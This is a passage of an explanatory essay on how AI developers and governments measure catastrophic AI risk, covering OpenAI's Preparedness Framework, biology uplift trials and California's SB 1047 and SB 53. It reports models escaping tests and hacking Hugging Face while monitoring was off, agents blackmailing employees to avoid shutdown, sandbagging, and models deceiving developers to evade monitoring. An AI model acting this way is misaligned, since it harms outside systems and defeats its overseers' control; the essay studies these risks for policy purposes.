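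OpenAI answers the charge of neglect by saying that in its research categories, staff are supposed to work out how the harm could happen and develop rigorous tests, after which a category can become a tracked one. This is better than ignoring risks that are hard to test. OpenAI also says openly that these risks could be severe, which keeps it well short of Yankelovich's third step, presuming that what can't be measured easily isn't important.

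But the promise is weaker than OpenAI's duties for tracked categories. OpenAI says it will review the research periodically and share summaries "where feasible", but it sets no deadline for producing a test. Some entries do have a planned response. For example, if OpenAI cannot overcome sandbagging, it may assume the model has the highest ability it could plausibly be hiding. Under that rule, missing information is a reason for caution, and OpenAI could extend the rule to other dangers that lack good tests.

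In the first version of the framework, OpenAI also committed to keep looking for catastrophic risks it had not yet identified. Mowshowitz defended giving these unknown dangers their own category, since the point of such a category is that nobody has to name the dangers first. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises only to review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

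### The AI agent incidents of 2026

While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in 2026, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Hacking ability was one of OpenAI's tracked categories, but escaping a test environment and acting independently fall mainly under its research categories for autonomy and undermining safeguards.

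In its 2025 entry on hacking, OpenAI had already warned that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past the company's isolated test environments and its monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track the other risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, pointed out that hacking was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

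Despite the warning, OpenAI did not monitor the right model. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on this model because OpenAI had underestimated it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. This is reasonable when monitoring capacity is limited, but it fails when the estimate of risk is wrong. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning runs that involve tools and models above a certain ability. It estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

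The most serious test of the tracked categories came with a different model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. OpenAI had acted on test results before release and while it was still unsure of the rating. It had nothing comparable in place for the research categories.

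In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It said in August that it would revise the framework, but it still cited the 2025 version when it rated Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

OpenAI has started collecting reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports covering the previous six months. These could serve as precursor reports for autonomous models, although OpenAI's scheme is voluntary.

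### How European rules brought manipulation back

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale hacking; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy to meet the code and a Californian law, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

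OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all four of the code's risks, which puts manipulation back on a list of serious dangers 13 months after persuasion was removed from one. Manipulation here includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate the public. The framework also covers nuclear weapons and loss of control.

OpenAI treats these dangers unevenly. It defines three levels of ability each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, though it calls most of the loss-of-control levels exploratory. It defines no levels for manipulation, calls its whole approach to that danger exploratory, and says that monitoring models after release may be the best way to address it. For nuclear weapons, it repeats the limits it described in 2025.

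OpenAI has a fair argument about manipulation. A test in which a model persuades one volunteer in one conversation may reveal little about its effect on an election, and the company can watch for networks of accounts that spread propaganda. But monitoring finds only campaigns that use the company's own models, and only after they have begun. Under the code, OpenAI has had to state how it handles the risk, but the code has not yet led to a test that could delay a release.

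The new document also sets a much lower bar for severity, which includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Ordinary fraud still falls below this bar, mainly because each incident is counted separately. The $25 million Arup theft would have had to be forty times larger to reach $1 billion, but losses from fraud as a whole easily exceed that amount.

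### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect in February 2026. It concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, models that might sabotage the organizations using them, and AI that automates research. It set no formal threshold for hacking. Yet in April Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic said its policy had not required it to withhold the model.

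The decision shows that a developer can test for a danger and act on the result even if its list has no formal category for that danger. But outsiders cannot hold the company to such a decision, because the company made it voluntarily.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers biological and other weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research and models that resist human control. In September 2025 Google added harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations on a scale that could cause severe harm. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. The two companies had much the same evidence, so they disagreed largely about what counts as severe and what a developer should do about a harm that spreads through society.

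Google DeepMind (2025) said that its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity, and that it had sharpened the framework's definitions to identify the most critical threats. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, called a tracked capability level, in some areas.

### Government institutes and a public benchmark

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to covering both fraud and weapons. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also studies how models influence people and whether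 models could escape control.

The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples suggest that "demonstrable" includes harms that have not yet happened, because nobody had used an AI model to cause a mass-casualty biological attack. A risk can be demonstrable if a test shows that a model has the necessary ability.

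Even the looser meaning favours dangers that already have a test. Officials can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software by asking it to find some, but they would struggle to demonstrate that a model will seek power in circumstances nobody has yet created. The word gives them a reason to put that work off.

| Policy or institute | Biological weapons | Hacking | Manipulation | Loss of control | Fraud |
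|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Tracked | Tracked | Left out | Mostly research | Left out |
| OpenAI's 2026 legal framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, without levels | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Yes | No formal threshold | No | Yes | No |
| Google's framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US center's stated examples | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

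Other evaluators focus on everyday harms. AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry group MLCommons released in December 2024, measures how often a model gives unacceptable answers to thousands of prompts. Its twelve categories include violent crime, non-violent crime such as fraud, child sexual exploitation, suicide, hate and privacy. One category covers weapons that kill indiscriminately.

AILuminate therefore focuses mostly on everyday harms, but its purpose is to compare how ordinary chatbots respond to hazardous requests. It can detect that a model agreed to help with a weapon, but not whether the help would have worked. MLCommons also left out hazards it considered "untestable", which is sensible for a benchmark because a score for something nobody can test would be arbitrary. However, a buyer who sees a good grade may wrongly assume that it covers the hazards MLCommons left out.

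### The risks that 272 experts ranked highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides an outside view of what evaluators might be missing. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. After each round, the experts could read each other's anonymous reasons and change their answers. They rated the severity of the risks in their own areas of expertise from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance of catastrophe by late 2030. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

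These five risks came out as the most severe if companies and governments carry on as they are:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Can tests of a model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Largely |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Largely |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | No |
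| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | In part |

The order within this group means little because the averages differ by only 0.05. The percentages are also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief and say they agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which is a wide margin. People who specialize in a risk may also think it more serious than others do.

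The experts' answers support the developers' emphasis on weapons and hacking. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Disinformation and influence came third, at 22.1%, which conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. The experts also gave every one of the 24 risks, including everyday harms such as fraud, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe even if companies and governments made practical efforts to reduce it.

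The way experts add up losses may explain part of that result. Five years of internet crime at the rate the FBI recorded in 2025 would cost more than $100 billion. An expert can therefore call fraud catastrophic, but only by counting all the cases together rather than looking for a single disaster.

The largest gap in coverage is competition and the concentration of power. Biology quizzes and hacking exercises can't show whether companies are cutting safety work to release models sooner, or whether a few of them are gaining too much control. In a small example of the problem, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Measuring this danger would require studying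 the companies themselves, for instance by recording how long each one tests a model before release.

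## Testing whether AI helps make biological weapons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, although no such attack has happened. Testers have no cases to count, but they still have to choose between easy and hard measurements. A quiz gives a score within hours, while a trial in which beginners do real laboratory work takes months. In 2025 researchers used both kinds of test on much the same models and got very different results.

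### From quizzes to laboratory trials

The cheapest test is a multiple-choice quiz that a computer marks. Bengio and colleagues cite one on solving laboratory problems in which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts who took it. Once specialists have written the questions, testing another model costs little more than the computing time. But specialists write the questions in technical language, and a beginner using the model may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

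Testers can also have experts grade longer answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google once asked specialists to judge a model's replies to 50 hostile questions. Experts can grade people's work too. In a study OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, those with GPT-4 scored higher on average, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, but either difference could have been due to chance.

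In red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to produce dangerous material. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises stop once the harmful text appears, without testing whether a user could act on it. The reports also rarely compare the text with what the same user could have found using a search engine.

A randomized trial of uplift makes that comparison by setting novices harmless work with or without a model. The times below are rough.

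| Format | Time needed | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | Hours | Writing the questions | Whether a person can get the answers and use them |
| Expert-graded answers | Days or weeks | Specialists' time | Whether the advice works in practice |
| Red-teaming | Days or weeks | Specialists' time | What people could find without the model |
| Trial with written or computer tasks | Weeks or months | Participants' pay | Manual skill |
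| Trial with laboratory tasks | Months | Pay, staff and a laboratory | Getting materials, and the weapon itself |

In the largest laboratory trial so far, 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours of paid time. At $20 an hour, their pay alone would have been about $450,000. A study of actual weapons work could also violate international treaties or national security rules.

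### Automated tests and deep dives at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 framework divides the work between fast tests and slow ones. Every model it covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests that use a proxy for the dangerous ability. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, and a score above it suggests that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Slower "deep dives", which include questioning by experts, assessments by outside groups and laboratory studies, check the automated results. OpenAI said it split the tests this way because it now released improved models too often to study each one slowly.

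The company tries to keep a dangerous model from passing the fast tests by accident. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do. A group of senior staff then reviews the scores and can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive.

If the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the reviewers may stop without a deep dive. This saves time, but deep dives will then mostly catch false alarms. To learn how often the fast tests miss a dangerous model, OpenAI would also have to run deep dives on some models that had passed, as English hospital inspectors did when they visited some trusts at random. OpenAI promises "periodic deeper dives" in the framework to validate the automated tests, but doesn't specify how often.

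### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience, and all of them received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Everyone worked on five harmless laboratory tasks over eight weeks, without a teacher. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

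The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI being either a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

The trial was so imprecise because hardly anyone finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

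The arithmetic of the drunkard's search can be used to estimate how much to conclude from this result. Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double a novice's odds or to make no difference. The trial had a 64% chance of finding no effect if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if AI made no difference. The probability that AI doubles the odds therefore falls from 50% to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

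Other results from the trial favoured AI slightly. People with AI succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. On the core task that most people completed, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the work, leading at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

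Even a modest benefit could matter if it recurred at every step of a project. In the example of the five-step cyberattack, a gain of the same size at each step made overall success more than five times as likely. But the trial did not test a whole project, and its participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

### Why AI helped more on paper

Another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 novices written and computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

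| Trial | Participants | What the researchers measured | AI group compared with internet group | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Accuracy on written and computer tasks | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues, main result | 153 | Finishing three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | 153 | Success on a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

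Both trials used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the gap. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because one is based on correct answers and the other on finished tasks. Still, AI clearly helped much less in the laboratory than on the quiz.

Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of good answers. Similarly, in the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better on the task that most of them completed. Both groups in that trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

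One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get by doing something or watching it done. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a less reassuring one. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, looking at a planning decision that required no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as getting it right, but only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded at the task, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was 41%, about twice the rate based on the original count.

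Some of the others would probably have failed in the laboratory anyway. But if bad advice held people back, better models could help somewhat even if people's skills stayed the same. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

British results fit the same pattern. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, a figure from the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Like the other large effects, this one was measured in written tasks. The institute also said that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. But some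 of Active Site's novices succeeded without one, so a comparison group is needed to show how much the model added.

All these results become outdated quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the Active Site trial was running, and participants got access to Anthropic's only four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published their findings six months later and warned against using them to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how quiz scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial as a spot check, or when the prediction passed a limit set in advance. So far they have few trials to base these predictions on, and many of those were very small.

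### Adding safeguards without proof of danger

Developers had to make decisions before any large laboratory trial had reported results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, but said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the protections unless the company had established that a model was far enough below a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic later explained that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons, because its test results had improved.

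That summer, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as having High ability in biology as a precaution, although it lacked what it called "definitive evidence". Google added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for biological and chemical risks. These included filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

In the fourth step of the McNamara fallacy, people say that what they cannot easily measure does not exist. The developers could not measure how much their models would help a would-be attacker, but they acted as though the help might be real. Waiting for the Active Site results would have left Claude Opus 4 without the extra protections for about nine months, and the results would not have settled the matter.

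A developer could take this reasoning too far, since nobody can rule out every imaginable harm. It was reasonable here because quiz scores had risen to expert level and the possible harm was enormous. The downside was also fairly small because the companies still released the models, though filters can get in the way of legitimate research. A developer would need more evidence to justify withholding a model altogether because it could not rule out harm.

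In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. But only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, so the figure mostly reflects models released before developers added the stronger safeguards.

### What the heart-drug trial showed about proxies

In a famous case from medicine, a proxy failed even though nobody had falsified or gamed it. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, and a heart monitor could show this within days. Many doctors assumed the drugs also saved lives and prescribed them.

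The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption. Its researchers first gave each patient a drug and checked on a heart monitor whether it reduced the extra beats. If it did, they randomly assigned the patient to stay on the drug or take a placebo. In 1991 Debra Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, even though the drugs had reduced these patients' extra beats.

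The extra beats did predict death in patients who took no drug. The mistake was to infer that drugs that reduced the beats would also reduce deaths, because the drugs could themselves cause fatal rhythms. To check a proxy properly, researchers therefore need a set of trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome, so they can see whether the treatments that changed the proxy most also changed the outcome most. Blood pressure passes this test, since drugs that lower it more tend to prevent more strokes, but many other proxies fail. A 2015 review of such comparisons for cancer drugs, by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, found that about half showed only a weak link between the proxy and survival.

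American regulators sometimes let a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on promising results on a proxy measure, but require it to run further trials to confirm the benefit. OpenAI's deep dives are meant to provide a similar check on its automated tests. But while drug companies can eventually count deaths, weapons testers would have to compare how often people with and without AI succeeded in making a weapon, and no ethical experiment could measure that.

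Researchers could run laboratory trials with several generations of models to check whether uplift on quizzes predicts uplift in harmless laboratory work. The 2025 trials provide one such comparison, which is not enough to establish a pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose comparing harmless tasks with one another. Before relying on a proxy, testers would have to show that it predicts results on similar tasks, for example by accounting for more than a quarter of the variation in those results. Even if a proxy met this modest standard, testers would still have to assume that the pattern extends to the dangerous task, which nobody is allowed to try.

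### Questionnaires, agents and alarms

Biology quizzes measure what a model can do, while other tests measure what it tends to do, often with a questionnaire that describes a situation and asks the model how it would act. In one example, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose a child to something lethal or keep the child safe and entertained, and almost any model can identify which answer the tester wants.

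Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers reveal little about AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act. A questionnaire states the moral choice and offers a few possible replies. An agent might have to notice the same choice among hundreds of emails and files, and could respond with a long series of actions that each look harmless. It can also remember earlier steps and adjust its plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum has presented this argument in a talk called *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*.

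Some evidence supports this view. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out when they work as agents. In one set of simulated office scenarios, agents blackmailed employees in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary, and a simulated office is only a proxy for a real one. They also exclude capability tests from their criticism. With weapons, the easy test seems to have made the risk look too large rather than too small, since quizzes overstated how much models helped novices in the laboratory.

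Safety benchmarks in general tend to measure what is easy to score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks defined in advance, and about 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which don't measure how serious each failure was. Only about a third specified which risks they left out. Developers have begun to build tests closer to an agent's actual work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw laboratory data.

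The best defence of cheap tests is that a dangerous answer to a simple questionnaire is a good reason to study a model more closely, even if a safe answer proves little. Suppose a developer builds 20 models in a year, and two of them would substantially help a novice make a weapon. A questionnaire flags 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the others, or about seven models. The developer can then run seven laboratory trials instead of 20, with about a one in ten chance of missing at least one of the dangerous models.

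A quiz used as an alarm has to catch nearly every dangerous model, so it would fail if a model deliberately did badly on it. It is also useful only if some models don't set it off. By early 2026 the leading models matched or beat experts on many biology quizzes, so an alarm set at expert level would go off for nearly every new one. Developers could raise the threshold, but they would need laboratory trials to know where to set it.

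## California's dispute over how much evidence of AI harm a law needs

A developer can add safeguards to its own model without proof that the model needs them, but a legislature that wants to require them of every developer has to justify the cost to people who doubt the danger is real. California's politicians fought over this in 2024, when the governor vetoed the bill SB 1047, and agreed on a milder law in 2025. By November 2026, after AI models had escaped from tests and hacked other organizations, the governor was asking for much of what he had rejected.

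### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers passed in late August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a rough version of the uplift comparison.

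Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was "unreasonable". These duties would have applied even if no one had yet used AI to cause a disaster.

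### The objections of 2024

The bill's opponents included Google, the open-source organization Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress, as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported. One of the eight was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. She thought the bill was skewed toward hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as discrimination, misinformation and fake sexual images. She also objected that the standard tests developers would need to comply did not exist yet.

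In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered with evidence about what models could do. He cited a specialist who had tested one model intensively and found that such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year. He argued that lawmakers would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear.

Lofgren asked for evidence of harm, while Wiener offered evidence of capability, so both could be right about the facts. Lofgren was also right that the tests were immature. A year later, the largest laboratory trial did not settle whether AI helped novices. But her standard is hard to accept for a danger this large, because even a well-funded trial might not meet it.

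Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His reasons differed from Lofgren's, although his critics often group the two together. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and warned that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which suggests studying where their abilities are heading. Forecasts and capability tests could meet that demand for evidence. He gave no evidence for his own prediction about smaller models.

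### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state, and in June they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Their evidence included experiments, history, modelling and simulations, not only harms that had already happened. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety work, that outsiders check it, and that the state collect reports of incidents.

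Wiener then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow their advice, as he describes in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
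|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Limit on release | No release if the risk is "unreasonable" | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
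| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They choose their own thresholds and tests. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report serious dangers.

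The definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with weapons, models that evade control, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. These crimes include theft by deception, so a single enormous fraud could count.

The two bills also define a reportable incident very differently. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to report a theft of the model, a critical failure of their controls, or a model acting on its own, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. These are precursors, of the kind nuclear regulators collect. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm:

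- Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

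Lawmakers wanted the reports to warn them of emerging dangers, but in most cases the law requires a report only after people have been hurt.

### The law's first year

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. A break-in that injures nobody can meet the threshold only if the damage is enormous or the model deceived its own developer. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, since it covered failed controls and models acting on their own.

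SB 1047 might still not have prevented the attack. It did not require developers to assess a model for critical harms while they were using it only for training or reasonable evaluation, and this model was being tested. An auditor might have noticed that monitoring was switched off, but a yearly audit could easily have come too late.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft tougher rules, which CalMatters described as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 16 November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI and claimed that poor security had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

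Two days later Newsom published the recommendations he had ordered. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The recommendations call for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and wider incident reporting. They would also limit the use of AI to design its own successors and let the state order an emergency shutdown, which goes beyond SB 1047.

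These are only proposals. California has passed laws to accredit and register AI auditors, but no law yet requires developers to hire one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, which also cover incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of reported incidents every year from 2027. Unless lawmakers lower the reporting threshold, these summaries could be very short even in years with many escapes.

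Newsom can fairly say that he changed his position when the evidence changed. The state was also lucky that its evidence came from models escaping tests and hacking a company, which was a warning before anything worse happened. An engineered epidemic might come without such a warning, because the first one could already be a catastrophe.

### The case for demanding evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known critics of policy based on speculative AI risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as saying that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level general AI, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Experts who put the chance of human extinction at 10% or 0.1% cannot check their estimates against a record of outcomes, as an insurer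 can with its forecasts of house fires.

The objection is strong against cost-benefit calculations that use such a number, but weaker against SB 1047, which did not require anyone to estimate the chance of extinction. Developers would have had to find out whether a model could help make a weapon, which testers can at least partly check. But someone would still have had to decide when a risk became "unreasonable", and that involves judging probability, even if no one writes down a number.

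Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Lofgren, for example, feared that SB 1047 would stop companies from releasing open models, which small firms and researchers rely on, because the original developer might be liable for what others did with them. This argument is a serious objection to banning open models on a hunch, but a weak one to requiring a company with $500 million in revenue to write down how it tests for danger.

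The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which means making society better able to withstand a wide range of attacks and accidents. A company that fixes flaws in its software is safer from hackers whether or not they use AI. A firm that checks orders for synthetic DNA can stop a would-be poisoner whether he learned from an AI or elsewhere. Such measures are useful even if the feared AI attack never happens, so they are attractive when people disagree about how likely it is. But they cost money, and officials still have to guess which attacks to prepare for. It is also unclear what resilience would mean for a model that its developer cannot control.

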